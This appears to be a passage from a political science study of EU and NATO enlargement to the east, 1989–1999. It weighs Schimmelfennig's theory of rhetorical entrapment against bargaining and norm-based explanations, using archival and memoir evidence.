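Honest doubt that the candidates would ever get in would explain the 1993 consent equally well. If their chance really was only one in five, consenting was a reasonable gamble that happened to go wrong.

A member state that has seen rhetorical entrapment once should be harder to entrap again. The Netherlands acted somewhat like this over the EU's association agreement with Ukraine. After Dutch voters rejected the agreement in a consultative referendum, the government ratified it only once all the member states had accepted an addendum stating that it gave Ukraine no prospect of joining the EU. The government in effect refused to make the initial commitment that could later entrap it, although it did so more because of the voters than out of foresight.

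The last column is the weak point of the arithmetic, because nobody can measure standing directly. It would be easy to claim after the fact that a member that consented must have faced a loss of standing greater than 3 if it refused, and that a member that cast a veto must have faced a smaller one. The scope conditions partly protect the theory from this, because a researcher can check how clear a standard is, and how committed a government is to it, without knowing how the government voted.

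### A promise that changed its meaning

NATO's enlargement is harder than the EU's to explain by earlier commitments. The Community's treaty had invited other Europeans to apply, whereas NATO was a Cold War alliance, and a Polish request to join it might have been a step toward nuclear war. In *Constructing institutional interests*, Fierke and Wiener (1999) identify the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 as a commitment that stood above both organizations. The Act was an agreement between states of the eastern and western blocs and included a section on human rights.

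Rhetorical explanations treat promises about enlargement as speech acts, which are utterances that do something instead of describing something. For example, saying "I do" at a wedding makes a marriage, and declaring war creates a state of war. Špehar and Jerbić (2015), in *Speech act theory and the European integration*, trace the idea of speech acts to the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle. What an utterance does depends on its setting, so the same promise can come to mean something else when the setting changes.

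The communist governments promised at Helsinki to respect human rights. In 1976 and 1977, dissidents in Poland's Workers' Defence Committee and Czechoslovakia's Charter 77 pointed out that the governments had not kept this promise, and Western leaders encouraged them. In 1983 Lord Carrington, a former British foreign secretary, wrote of "a political and moral responsibility to uphold their right to freedom". Nobody was offering the dissidents' countries membership of NATO or the Community. Praising the dissidents mainly helped Western governments explain what the alliance was defending.

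After the regimes fell, several of the dissidents came to lead their countries. They turned their old method on the West, comparing what its leaders had said about freedom with what they were now doing about membership. In Fierke and Wiener's terms, the promise had become a threat, because breaking it could destabilise the new democracies and would damage NATO and the EU's self-image as the winners of a contest over democratic values. Fierke and Wiener argue that a government's identity depends on others recognising it, so a government has reason to keep a promise even when it would benefit from breaking it.

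This explains why NATO and the EU came under pressure at the same time, but it explains less well why they had to respond by offering membership. The Final Act did not promise membership, and a Western government could have honoured its words about freedom by giving aid and opening its markets. NATO was also promising Russia a genuine partnership, which Russia thought incompatible with the alliance moving east. Fierke and Wiener attribute NATO's change of course to the conflict between those two promises, but the fact that promises are binding does not by itself explain which of the two a government will keep.

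In *Twisting tongues and twisting arms* (2007), Ronald Krebs and Patrick Thaddeus Jackson argue that persuasion is a poor way to explain what rhetoric does, both in theory and as something to research, and they propose coercion instead. In their account, opponents give way because they have run out of replies that the audience will accept, whether or not they feel ashamed or care about the values. This assumes less about the opponent than Schimmelfennig's version does but more about the audience, which has to be able to punish an unacceptable reply.

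### From playing the part to believing in it

In the debate by Leuffen and colleagues, Thomas Risse addresses how much a government must believe in shared values for entrapment to work. He uses the political scientist Jeffrey Checkel's distinction between thin socialization, in which an actor only plays its role, and deep socialization, in which it also believes in the values. Entrapment requires at least thin socialization, because a member that did not know its role could not tell when it was failing to play it. The role must also be strong enough to override other interests, such as a western ally's wish not to risk its own survival for a small Baltic state on Russia's border.

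Ulrich Sedelmeier gives belief a larger role than Schimmelfennig does. In his own work on enlargement, members use their arguments sincerely. They collectively talk themselves into a responsibility for the east, and because they have internalized the norm, they hold themselves to it without anyone else having to shame them. This self-entrapment looks the same in public as the process Schimmelfennig describes. The difference should appear in private, where a government that only fears exposure can say what it thinks, while one that feels bound by its own words will still hold back. Minutes of private meetings are therefore much better evidence than summit communiqués, which are of little use for distinguishing the two explanations.

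Sjursen objects to the way Schimmelfennig sets up the problem. He assumes that governments are selfish, partly for the sake of a simple theory, and then needs a trap to explain why they behaved otherwise. Since nobody can see into a minister's heart, Sjursen prefers to ask which arguments were capable of winning support. She sorts them into three groups:

- Pragmatic arguments appeal to what enlargement will bring, such as trade or security.
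- Moral arguments appeal to principles that anyone should accept, such as democracy and human rights.
- Ethical-political arguments appeal to what the members of a particular community owe one another.

Universal principles such as democracy and rights cannot explain where the EU stops, since on those grounds alone Canada could join. Sjursen finds that leaders described Central and Eastern Europe as a part of "us" that had to be returned, but Turkey as a strategic partner. The journal version, *Why Expand?* (Sjursen 2002), concludes that a "kinship-based duty" was particularly important in mobilising support for eastern enlargement.

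The striking contrast with Turkey does not isolate the effect of kinship. Turkey also had nearly 58 million people on Sjursen's figures, a relatively weak economy, a troubled human rights record and a dispute with Greece over Cyprus. Any of these could have held it back even if everyone had thought of it as family. Sjursen later put more weight on universal principles. *A certain sense of Europe?* (Sjursen, 2012) reviewed past enlargements and found that these principles had more influence than a sense of European distinctiveness, though that sense was present to some extent.

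The Commission's enlargement report for 2000 included a section on the benefits of enlargement, mostly stability and security. Officials told Sjursen that they had included it to convince the candidates of the EU's commitment, which they assumed required arguing that the EU would gain. She takes this as evidence that there was no hidden agenda of self-interest. It also suggests that officials expected the candidates to trust a commitment based on self-interest more than one based on duty.

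Spain's case shows how hard it is to choose between these accounts. According to Sjursen, a veto would have made sense on material grounds, but the Spanish authorities considered it morally unacceptable because Spain had once been in the candidates' position. An official may say this out of a sense of duty, because they know what is expected of a good member, or because they have found that no other answer is respectable.

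Deeply socialized governments would have believed that a European democracy was entitled to join. They would have said so in 1990, without years of pressure, and would not have fought over steel and beef in the meantime. Deep socialization therefore explains the reluctant members' behavior in those years poorly, though it may still accurately describe some of the people listening to those members.

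Rhetorical entrapment requires at least some influential members of the audience to believe in the shared values. Risse asks where those values come from if all the actors are merely strategic. Shame works only if someone watching would think less of the offender, and if all the actors were cynics and knew this about one another, inconsistency would not damage anyone's reputation. Replying to Leuffen and colleagues, Schimmelfennig maintains that an actor that does not believe in the values can still be entrapped if it wants the community's respect, and he praises Risse's answer on how much belief is needed.

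This is a sensible division of labour, but it leaves the origin of the values outside the theory. A cynic might act for a while on the mistaken belief that others are sincere, though one frank conversation could correct it. Schimmelfennig also cites work by Daniel Thomas showing that liberal democracy became part of the EU's membership norm, the shared rule about what kind of state is entitled to join, only gradually from the 1960s, and that the consensus broke down after 2005. Rhetorical action can explain how governments used the norm in the 1990s, but not how it was established.

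### What each explanation predicts

Vetoes offer the most direct test, and Sedelmeier derives two expectations about them from Schimmelfennig's theory. The first is that members will veto a candidate only on grounds that the community's norms allow. The second is that any member casting a veto it cannot justify on those grounds will have moved away from the community's values. The absence of a veto is weaker evidence than it seems, because a member may have threatened one to get better terms.

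The table lists these expectations alongside those of the other explanations. The theorists stated some of them, and the rest follow from the logic of each explanation.

| Explanation | Timing of the commitment | Silence | Choice of candidates | Use of vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | When gains, power or compensation make a deal possible | Losers object until someone pays them | Those that bring the largest gains or need the least compensation | Losers threaten them until the terms improve |
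| Rhetorical entrapment | In small steps after public claims, before anyone has settled the costs | Public objections to the principle stop; private dislike and haggling continue | Those that best meet the published standard | Only on grounds the standard allows, or by members that have drifted from it |
| Rhetorical coercion | When opponents run out of acceptable replies | Opponents fall silent in public, whatever they think | Those whose claims the audience accepts | By members with an acceptable reply or a different audience |
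| Promises as speech acts | After 1989, when old promises took on a new meaning, in both clubs | Members argue about when and how, without disowning the promise | Those the West encouraged during the Cold War | Rare while members want recognition for keeping their word |
| Sincere self-entrapment | As members build up a shared sense of responsibility | Members hold back in private too | Those for whom members have declared a responsibility | Rare even where nobody would punish one |
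| Duty to kin | Sooner for kin, even at a high cost | Few objections to kin; open talk of interests with others | Those that members regard as "one of us" | Rare against kin, likelier against others |
| Deep socialization | As soon as a candidate meets the norms, without pressure | Little dissent to hide | Every European state that meets the norms | Only against candidates that fall short |

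## Documents on the EU's decision, 1989 to 1998

If shame kept reluctant governments committed to enlargement, the record should contain public appeals to their values and a series of small commitments, followed by silence about the goal while governments bargained over the details. Schimmelfennig looked for this pattern in the years from the fall of the Berlin Wall to March 1998, when the EU opened accession talks with the first five eastern candidates. He worked mostly from public statements because governments had not yet opened their files. Historians have since read some of the internal papers, which support parts of his account and change others.

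### What the case study rests on

Schimmelfennig used summit conclusions, treaties, speeches and press statements, many of them from the daily bulletin of the news agency Agence Europe. He also used the memoirs of Hubert Védrine, an adviser to President Mitterrand, other scholars' research, and an interview with a staff member of Hans van den Broek, one of the commissioners who dealt with enlargement.

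He first established what each government wanted. For the twelve older members, he relied on positions they had taken before 1993, so that he would not mistake later concessions for preferences. He then asked what the governments would have agreed on if only interests and power had counted, and concluded that they would have stopped at association. Finally, he looked at the arguments politicians used as policy moved beyond association, and at how the reluctant members answered.

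He admits that public statements cannot reveal motives, but the way he selects quotations is also a problem. He presents them as typical without counting them, so readers cannot tell how often leaders appealed to shared values and how often they talked about trade or security.

### Who wanted enlargement

Members near the eastern border generally wanted enlargement, and distant ones generally did not. Schimmelfennig treats distance as a rough measure of what a member could gain from trade with the region and from its stability. His trade figures are for 1996:

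| Member | Share of EU exports to the region | Share of EU output | Position on an early commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 41.2% | 27.4% | For |
| Austria | 8.8% | 2.7% | For |
| Finland | 3.1% | 1.5% | For |
| Sweden | 3.1% | 2.9% | For |
| Denmark | 2.0% | 2.0% | For |
| Britain | 5.6% | 13.4% | For |
| Italy | 16.1% | 14.1% | Reluctant |
| Belgium and Luxembourg | 3.8% | 3.3% | Reluctant |
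| Netherlands | 4.5% | 4.6% | Reluctant |
| Greece | 1.4% | 1.4% | Reluctant |
| France | 7.4% | 17.8% | Reluctant |
| Ireland | 0.6% | 0.8% | Reluctant |
| Spain | 2.0% | 6.8% | Reluctant |
| Portugal | 0.2% | 1.3% | Reluctant |

Germany, Austria and Finland sold far more to the region than the size of their economies would suggest, while France, Spain and Portugal sold far less. This fits their positions on enlargement well, but trade alone predicts the other governments' positions poorly. Britain and France had almost the same ratio of export share to output share, about 0.42, but took opposite sides. So did Denmark and Greece, whose export shares equaled their output shares.

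Schimmelfennig explains the exceptions by other interests, such as the British government's hope for a looser Community. Italy worried that the east would draw attention and money away from the Mediterranean, and Greece cared more about getting Cyprus in. These explanations are plausible, but with so many interests to choose from, self-interest could explain almost any position. The figures also date from after the association agreements began to open trade, so they are an imperfect guide to what governments expected in 1990.

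Because the candidates depended on trade with the EU, they had little leverage, and their supporters inside the Community had hardly more. Even Germany did only 9 percent of its trade with the region, compared with well over half with its EU partners.

### Appeals to the members' own words

In December 1989, a month after the Berlin Wall fell, the Community's leaders met in Strasbourg and declared that their objective was still "overcoming the divisions of Europe". They were considering an aid programme for Poland and Hungary and did not mention membership. The new eastern governments nevertheless read the declaration as a promise, and quoted it whenever the Community protected its markets or put off the question of accession.

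Some western leaders supported the eastern countries. In August 1990 the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, called on the Community to declare that it would accept them as members once they were ready. She argued that it could not say "in one breath that they are part of Europe" and then call itself too exclusive to admit them. A year later, during the attempted coup in Moscow, Commission President Jacques Delors criticized governments that made "fine speeches with a sob in your voice on Sunday" and opposed trade concessions on Monday.

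Both were comparing what members said with what they did, which is how the theory expects shaming to work, but neither was a neutral judge of consistency. In the same speech Thatcher warned that the eastern Europeans had not thrown off central control only to find it again in Brussels. Klaus Kinkel, the German foreign minister, later denied that Germany's concern for the candidates had anything to do with national interest. Germany had more to gain than any other member, so his denial is better evidence of which arguments were respectable than of German motives.

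Other appeals, such as Czech President Václav Havel's 1994 speech to the European Parliament, are harder to classify. Havel urged the Union to broaden on the basis of the best European values and warned that the continent's future could otherwise fall to "fools, fanatics, populists, and demagogues". Schimmelfennig counts this as an appeal to the Community's founding ideals, but it was also a warning about security that a listener who cared nothing for the ideals could have taken seriously.

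### From Lisbon to the opening of talks

The Commission made the most systematic attempt to turn such words into policy in *Europe and the Challenge of Enlargement*, its report to the Lisbon summit of June 1992. The report came only six months after the first association agreements were signed. The Commission wrote that the Community "has never been a closed club" and could not now refuse its responsibilities to the continent. It also reminded members that Europe stood for values that people in the east had kept alive under oppression.

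The leaders attached the report to their conclusions. They agreed that openness to European states that met the conditions was fundamental to the European project, but they still described accession as something the eastern countries "seek". They kept that wording until the Copenhagen promise of June 1993.

In December 1994, at Essen, EU leaders adopted a programme to bring the candidates into line with the single market. A year later, in Madrid, they asked the Commission to speed up its opinions on the individual applications and to study how enlargement would affect the Union's policies, so that membership talks could start once the members had finished revising the treaties. The revision ended in 1997, and the talks opened in March 1998.

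### Signs that opponents fell silent

According to Védrine's memoirs, Mitterrand felt he was in a morally awkward position as long as he resisted German and eastern European pressure. In 1991 France signed treaties with Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland supporting their wish to join the Community, but continued to obstruct any such commitment by the Community as a whole. József Antall, the Hungarian prime minister, drew attention to this inconsistency with a compliment: "I have confidence in the French President's word."

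This account is close to what the theory describes, but it comes from a loyal adviser writing after the event, and a troubled conscience is a more flattering explanation of French policy than weakness or calculation. The treaties, which are firmer evidence, show that France was willing to say one thing to the candidates and another in Brussels, and that the candidates could cite what France had told them to challenge its position there.

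While negotiating the association agreements, the Commission went beyond its instructions by writing into the draft preamble that the agreements would help the associates reach their goal of accession. No member formally objected. The Lisbon report also treated accession almost as settled policy. Alan Mayhew, whose history of the policy Schimmelfennig cites, found that members barely discussed accession at the Edinburgh summit in December 1992 and did not dispute it in the long negotiations before Copenhagen.

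Mayhew also noticed that leaders at summits agreed easily on the goal of accession, while "the minor trade concessions proved very difficult to negotiate". Disputes over trade protection delayed an interim agreement with Bulgaria for more than half a year. Italy delayed the start of association talks with Slovenia by almost a year over property that Yugoslavia had nationalised after the war, and then delayed the signing by more than six months. So governments were willing to obstruct the candidates, but none used this power to oppose the principle of enlargement.

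In September 1997, Belgium, France and Italy declared that the Union had to strengthen its institutions before it enlarged, but took care to explain that they did not want to block the candidates. Other governments hesitated to sign because the declaration might make them look like opponents of enlargement. Their hesitation is stronger evidence of concern for reputation than silence, which can mean indifference. They may have feared losing standing among their partners, as Schimmelfennig supposes, or simply goodwill in countries where they hoped to do business.

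There was similarly little debate in French domestic politics. De la Serre and Lequesne observed in *Frankreich* that by 1994 only parties at the far edges of the spectrum seemed to stand outside a consensus on the main European questions, including enlargement. They called the consensus unconvincing. One would expect such a consensus if politicians had stopped arguing without changing their minds, but it could equally have arisen because they were occupied with an election and other disputes.

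### Would distant costs produce the same silence?

Schimmelfennig accepts that the long delay before accession made it easier for members to consent, and a bargaining theorist can give the delay much more weight. Governments have little reason to oppose a promise that places no burden on them for ten years, whereas the burden of beef and steel imports is immediate. Easy agreement on accession and bitter disputes over trade are therefore what one would expect from governments that looked only at their own interests.

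However, the fact that the costs lay far in the future does not easily explain why the Twelve agreed in 1993. Accession was even further away in 1990, yet they refused then to name it as a shared goal, and they were still avoiding a firm promise at the end of 1992. If the reluctant members agreed because accession was distant, they had no reason to hold out for three years. By 1993, either refusing had become harder or agreeing had become more attractive.

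By the autumn of 1997 the costs were clearer. The Commission had proposed a way to pay for enlargement within the existing limit on spending, and Spain, Greece, Portugal and Ireland disputed that this was possible. They argued about money, not about whether the candidates should join. Entrapment predicts this, but a government that already intended to consent and wanted money in return could also sensibly open negotiations this way.

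Moravcsik and Vachudova raise a more basic objection. A norm may cause governments to follow it, or a lasting interest may lead them both to proclaim the norm and to act on it later. Western Europe had an interest in a stable, capitalist and democratic east throughout the Cold War and afterwards. That interest could have produced both the promises of the 1950s and the enlargement of 2004, even if the promises had no influence on the enlargement. They argue that Schimmelfennig's reading depends on the claim that association would have served the members better, which nobody can observe.

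The objection is strongest for the Community as a whole and for Germany, and weaker for Portugal, whose gain from accession rather than association is still hard to identify.

### What Commission officials wrote in private

Internal papers can help because officials did not write them to impress the candidates. For *L'allargamento a est dell'Unione Europea nei documenti della Commissione europea*, Bucarelli (2024) examined the files of Commission officials in the EU's historical archives. The Commission appears more hesitant there than in its Lisbon report. Graham Avery, who worked on enlargement, recalled in a later interview that the subject had been something of a taboo and that nobody could make forecasts or plans about it. A draft paper addressed to Avery in February 1992, four months before Lisbon, stated that the association agreements were neither a first stage of accession nor a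 promise of it.

The doubts were mainly economic. No country had yet turned a badly run planned economy into a market economy, and the paper noted that even Spain and Portugal, which had also emerged from dictatorship, had started with private enterprise in place. As late as 1995, Commission officials estimated that the candidates' combined economies were about the size of the Netherlands' economy, with seven times the population.

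Schimmelfennig knew that the Commission was divided, and credited two commissioners, Frans Andriessen and later van den Broek, with winning majorities for their proposals. The files show a much wider gap between the Commission's public and private positions than he described. This counts somewhat against Sedelmeier's idea that policymakers had sincerely committed themselves and would hold back objections even among colleagues. Still, the officials Bucarelli quotes worried about the candidates' readiness and cost, and do not seem to have questioned whether a European democracy that was ready should be admitted.

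The files also change the meaning of the silence at Edinburgh. In September 1992 Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland sent the Commission a memorandum asking the Community to state that it shared their goal of membership. They wanted talks to begin by 1996, and asked members to judge them by the health of their political and economic systems rather than their wealth. They wrote that a simple declaration would be the lifeline they needed.

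Commission officials recommended making the declaration, but without dates. They expected that the worst of the economic pain was still to come and feared that it would bring migration, unrest and extremism. They wanted to promise membership partly because the prospect would give the eastern governments something to offer voters who were losing jobs and income.

The members did not take up the proposal. In October John Major, Britain's prime minister and then president of the Community, met the region's leaders. They discussed membership only briefly, and Major said he hoped they would join but spoke only for himself. In December the members' leaders met in Edinburgh and left the question to their next summit, in Copenhagen. By then Danish voters had rejected the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union, French voters had barely approved it, and a currency crisis had driven Britain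 and Italy out of the European exchange-rate system.

Schimmelfennig reads the lack of discussion at Edinburgh as a sign that opponents could no longer speak up. Bucarelli's account suggests that the leaders avoided answering a specific request. That is still consistent with embarrassment, since nobody seems to have said no. But at that point silence helped the reluctant members, who kept association in place for another six months without consequence, even though Britain, which supposedly wanted a commitment, chaired the meeting.

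### Why the answer changed in 1993

Bucarelli attributes the change mostly to the wars in Yugoslavia. During the first half of 1993, as the fighting in Bosnia went on, discussion in Brussels shifted from whether the Community could afford enlargement to what might happen without it. Association no longer seemed enough. Governments that wanted to join would have to respect minorities and settle disputes with their neighbours, and the Community could stop their accession if they did not.

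This fits Vachudova's argument that association could not lock in reform, and it would explain why the commitment came in 1993 rather than 1990. If Bucarelli is right, reluctant governments may have consented more out of fear than embarrassment.

The evidence for this is good on the general mood but thinner on the decision. The Commission already warned of nationalism and unrest in its drafts from the autumn of 1992, yet the members still put off the declaration that December. A Commission report that ranked peace and security alongside economic considerations dates from the end of 1995, well after Copenhagen. The best evidence from the months before Copenhagen is a speech Delors gave in Hanover in April 1993, arguing that political cooperation with the east now had to move faster than economic integration. It was a public speech by an advocate, the same kind of source Schimmelfennig used.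 Delors also appealed in it to the vision of the Community's founders, so it doesn't help decide between the two explanations.

The German foreign ministry's files for 1993 show how much the war in Yugoslavia preoccupied governments. Miard-Delacroix, Wirsching and Creuzberger write in *Deutsche Außenpolitik im Jahre 1993*, their introduction to the published documents, that Yugoslavia takes up more space in the files than any other subject and came up in almost every bilateral meeting. They do not link it directly to the Copenhagen decision. For that decision, they quote a circular written two days after the summit, in which the ministry said Germany had worked for it from the start for "overriding political" reasons.

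The circular confirms that Germany was among the early supporters. It does not explain the political reasons, which could include stability, German influence or a sense of obligation. German files also provide little evidence about entrapment, because Germany did not need to be shamed into supporting enlargement. Miard-Delacroix and colleagues also find that members were more flexible about enlarging the EU than about enlarging NATO, where they worried about Russia's reaction. The candidates wanted to join both, so promising EU membership may have seemed the safer response. Franzen, Peter and colleagues, in *Akten zur Auswärtigen Politik der Bundesrepublik Deutschland 1994*, have since extended the published record by a year.

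### What Paris was trying to protect

France is a better test, since it was the most powerful of the reluctant members. Saunier, in *La négociation de Maastricht vue de Paris*, used the French presidency's archives to reconstruct what Mitterrand's government wanted between 1989 and 1991. The government planned a tightly integrated Union of the existing twelve members, with a common currency and foreign policy, inside a looser confederation that would include the east. French officials thought the eastern economies were not ready for membership. Above all, they wanted to tie a newly united Germany irreversibly to its partners.

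These papers support Schimmelfennig's description of French preferences. They also suggest that France had reasons beyond keeping the candidates out when it argued for deepening the Community before widening it. French leaders pursued the single currency and the tie to Germany as goals in themselves, and a quick enlargement might have endangered both.

That points to another reason for the change in 1993, one that doesn't depend on shame or the Yugoslav wars. France had insisted since 1990 that the Community finish the Maastricht Treaty before it dealt with enlargement. By the Copenhagen summit, members had signed the treaty and it was a few months from taking effect. France had largely obtained what it wanted, so it could drop its objection. Its preferred substitute for enlargement, a confederation, had also failed by then. According to *Franciaország és Közép-Európa*, a Hungarian study,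 only Mitterrand still held on to the idea.

*Treffen der Aussenminister von Deutschland, Frankreich und Polen* (Bundesregierung, 1994), the German government's text of the ministers' joint statement, records that France went further in 1994 and joined Germany in welcoming Poland's application and promising to support it. Saunier's account of the Maastricht negotiations cannot show why France did so. A French memorandum from the spring of 1993 would strongly support Schimmelfennig's case if it weighed the damage of a refusal, and would weaken it if it discussed only Bosnia or the currency. Spanish and Portuguese files would test his case in the same way, and they matter even more because those governments had less to gain.

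### Five candidates or ten

The last dispute before talks opened was about which applicants to include. In July 1997 the Commission recommended opening talks with only five of the ten. This suited Germany and Austria, which were close to most of the five. It disappointed Denmark and Sweden, which had championed all three Baltic states, and Italy, which favoured Bulgaria and Romania.

Schimmelfennig points out that Denmark, Italy and Sweden did not mention these attachments. They argued that leaving half the candidates behind would divide Europe again and discourage reformers in the countries that had to wait. The Danish minister warned against creating "new frontiers". Lykke Friis, whose analysis Schimmelfennig follows, thinks the argument won support because it matched the Union's image of itself as a club for all Europeans, not because its three sponsors had much bargaining power.

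Bucarelli found that governments expressed a similar worry in private. The sources include a confidential note on a lunch in July 1997 between van den Broek and the member states' ambassadors. Some governments doubted that it was wise to separate the candidates, because those left out might lose their reason to reform or might look for other partners. So governments also made at least part of the public argument in private. That part concerned how exclusion would affect the candidates' behaviour, which a government could care about for entirely selfish reasons.

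In Luxembourg in December 1997, the leaders compromised. They launched an accession process with all ten eastern candidates, but only the five that the Commission had recommended began negotiations the following March.

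## Records of NATO's decision, 1990 to 1999

At the Madrid summit in July 1997, five months before the EU's leaders met in Luxembourg, NATO also had to choose between admitting a few candidates and admitting many. Most of the sixteen allies wanted to invite five countries, but the United States wanted only the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland, and NATO invited those three.

During the summit, a Czech deputy foreign minister asked some American senators why they had chosen his country. They replied that the two sides liked each other and that "you talked it into our heads for so long" that they could not do otherwise. Schimmelfennig retells this story in *NATO's Enlargement to the East*, from one of his interviews with officials. He agrees that the Central Europeans talked a great deal, but concludes that American leadership and bargaining power mainly drove the decision. Rhetoric therefore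 has a smaller part in his account of NATO's enlargement than in his account of the EU's, unless it also persuaded Washington.

### The first requests

At first, the Central Europeans did not want to join NATO. In February 1990 Havel suggested dissolving the alliance and sending American troops home. Every Hungarian party's programme for that spring's election included neutrality. Many former dissidents hoped that the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, which had produced the Helsinki Final Act, would grow into a security system for the whole continent. But a few officials were already sounding out Washington. Also in February, Hungary's foreign minister told an American diplomat that a new NATO could provide "a political umbrella for Central Europe".

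During 1991 all three governments came to want NATO membership. Soviet troops cracked down in the Baltic republics in January, hardliners attempted a coup in Moscow in August, and war broke out in Yugoslavia. The Conference could do nothing about these events. Schimmelfennig concludes that the candidates wanted protection first and found the arguments afterwards. He notes that governments with doubtful democratic records, such as Albania's, were just as keen to join.

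Havel set out the main argument in Brussels in March 1991. He told the allies that they had encouraged people under communism to seek freedom for years and were now responsible for what happened to them. He said an alliance devoted to freedom and democracy should not stay closed forever to neighbours pursuing the same goals.

The allies responded warmly but offered very little. In June 1991 they declared their own security "inseparably linked to that of all other states in Europe". That month NATO's secretary general, Manfred Wörner, told visiting Russian politicians that he opposed expansion and that 13 of the 16 members agreed with him. The National Security Archive's *Russian president led to believe Partnership for Peace was alternative to expanded* (2018) includes the Russians' report. Wörner had reason to reassure this audience, but NATO's conduct matched what he said. It set up a council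 to consult with its former enemies but gave them no security guarantee.

### Plans under Bush

American officials discussed NATO membership for the new democracies in private well before they supported it in public. For *Eastbound and down*, Shifrinson (2020) read the papers of a committee of senior officials that prepared President George H. W. Bush's policy on Europe. In October 1990 the committee considered whether to signal that NATO might one day admit these countries. State Department officials saw no support for membership yet, but wrote that the United States "must not present NATO as a closed club". The committee postponed the decision, mainly to avoid provoking Moscow while Soviet troops were still leaving Central Europe.

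After the Soviet Union collapsed, American officials worried more about their own allies. France and Germany wanted the European Community to have a defence policy built on the Western European Union, a long-dormant pact whose members all belonged to NATO. In March 1992 American officials concluded that if the pact admitted Poland, its members would have to defend Poland, and a war there could then draw in the United States, which had made no commitment to Poland and would have had no vote on its admission. NATO would also lose its place as the main forum for European security. The officials called this "the worst possible outcome", which could be avoided by opening NATO to the countries the pact might admit.

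In June 1992 a member of the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy staff, wrote that "our consensus is that we do want to open up the Alliance". That month the deputy secretary of state, Lawrence Eagleburger, told the allies that NATO's membership might need to expand "at the appropriate time".

Shifrinson concludes that American officials wanted enlargement as a hedge against a Russian revival and, above all in 1991 and 1992, to stop Western Europe from building an alternative to NATO. He finds that these officials largely ignored the Central Europeans until they saw a threat to American influence. These papers are better evidence of motive than speeches.

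These papers are weaker evidence of a settled decision. The State Department's own European bureau had doubts, NATO had agreed to nothing, and Bush lost the election in November. Shifrinson accepts that nobody can know whether Bush would have gone ahead. The Central Europeans' requests also mattered more in the papers than his conclusion suggests. The consultative council was meant to deflect those requests, but it soon filled with former Soviet republics, and officials expected the Central Europeans to press for full membership just to stand apart from the rest. This is evidence that their lobbying was effective, but not that it worked through shame.

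### What moved Clinton

Havel and Wałęsa spoke to Bill Clinton about NATO expansion in April 1993, three months into his presidency, at the opening of the Holocaust Memorial Museum in Washington. According to Time's *How Clinton Decided on NATO Expansion*, they had made no progress with Bush, but Clinton was intrigued. His national security adviser, Anthony Lake, later said that the leaders' passion impressed Clinton, who was inclined towards expansion "from that day on".

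This meeting is the best evidence that appeals worked early in the decision-making. But Lake wanted enlargement himself, and Time reports that he and Secretary of State Warren Christopher already favoured it by then. The two visitors had also made much the same case to Bush's officials without success, so the outcome depended partly on who heard it.

James Goldgeier's *Not Whether but When* (1999) is the standard account of the decision, and Schimmelfennig mostly follows it. It describes Clinton as ready to agree to enlargement. He and Lake both believed that spreading democracy made the United States safer. They also needed a foreign policy, since critics accused Clinton of having none, and Lake hoped that promoting democracy would bring conservative Democrats back to the party.

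Enlargement also had electoral appeal. In 1992 Clinton had carried 12 of the 14 states with the largest populations of Eastern European descent, and those states supplied more than half of his electoral votes. His administration first presented its NATO policy in Milwaukee in January 1994, and in 1996 it chose Detroit and a heavily Polish suburb to announce that new members would join by 1999. Officials denied that elections were the origin of the policy. Charles Kupchan, who worked at the NSC in 1993, agreed with them, although he opposed enlargement and had no reason to protect the policy's reputation. Electoral politics probably explains why the administration persisted with enlargement better than it explains why the administration first became interested.

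Ronald Asmus, another source, took part in the events he describes. He was one of three analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, who made an influential case for enlargement in *Foreign Affairs* in 1993, and he joined the State Department in 1997. His book *Opening NATO's Door* (2002), like Goldgeier's, credits a small group of determined advocates, whom Central European leaders encouraged, with enlargement. Some historians think the RAND article was the main impetus for enlargement. Schimmelfennig doubts this, because the White House had started to favour enlargement before the article appeared.

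Germany's defence minister, Rühe, had the same arguments as Lake and a stronger national interest, but he did not have the backing of his head of government, Chancellor Helmut Kohl. Rühe had known Polish dissidents since before 1989, felt that Germany had a duty to Poland, and wanted his country to stop being the alliance's eastern frontier. He called publicly for new members in March 1993, before Clinton had met Havel and Wałęsa, but the foreign minister, Klaus Kinkel, feared the effect on Russia. When Rühe pressed the allies' defence ministers that October, he won support from Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway but got no commitment.

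### The Partnership for Peace and the sentence in Prague

Most of the American bureaucracy opposed enlargement in 1993. In September two State Department officials, Lynn Davis and Stephen Flanagan, proposed admitting countries in stages, ending with Ukraine, Belarus and Russia in 2005. Flanagan had served under Bush, and in May 1991 had advised leaving open the possibility of membership. The Defense Department rejected their timetable. In October the agencies settled on the Partnership for Peace and a statement that NATO was open to new members in principle.

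Advocates of enlargement treated the statement as a commitment, though opponents considered it a courtesy. The ambiguity was also useful abroad. Christopher presented the plan to Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, as a partnership for everyone rather than membership for some, and Yeltsin called it "genius". But Wałęsa called it "Yalta II", after the 1945 conference that many Poles blame for abandoning them to Stalin.

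In December 1993 NATO's spokesman still treated enlargement as an open question. Shea (1993), in *Extending NATO Eastward*, told a conference in Rome that people were asking whether NATO should enlarge and, if so, when and how. A month later, in Prague, Clinton said the question was "no longer whether NATO will take on new members but when and how".

Lake and his staff added that sentence, which was not in the talking points the agencies had prepared. In private during the same visit, Clinton told Havel that the allies had no consensus on extending formal guarantees and that Russia might react badly. He was therefore promising more in public than he could yet deliver. Havel had said he would be happy if Prague came to stand for Europe's alliance as Yalta had stood for its division, which would have made it awkward for any guest to be vague.

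The sceptics in Washington dismissed the sentence as rhetoric. In September 1994 Richard Holbrooke, newly in charge of European policy at the State Department, told officials at a meeting that the president's policy was to enlarge NATO and that they had to carry it out. When Pentagon officials objected, he accused them of disloyalty. Secretary of Defense William Perry asked to meet Clinton to settle the matter, and in December Clinton sided with Lake and Holbrooke.

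Lake and Holbrooke used a public promise to defeat people who disliked it, which looks like rhetorical entrapment inside a single government. But the sceptics gave way mainly because the president could give them orders, rather than out of shame.

### Reasons given in secret

In October 1994, before that argument was over, Lake sent the heads of the State and Defense Departments a secret plan, the *NSC Staff Paper on NATO Expansion* (Lake, 1994). The plan's first reason for expansion was to spread stability eastward and support democratic reform. A second was insurance against Russia, but the staff wrote that this "strategic hedge" rationale would be "kept in the background only, rarely articulated".

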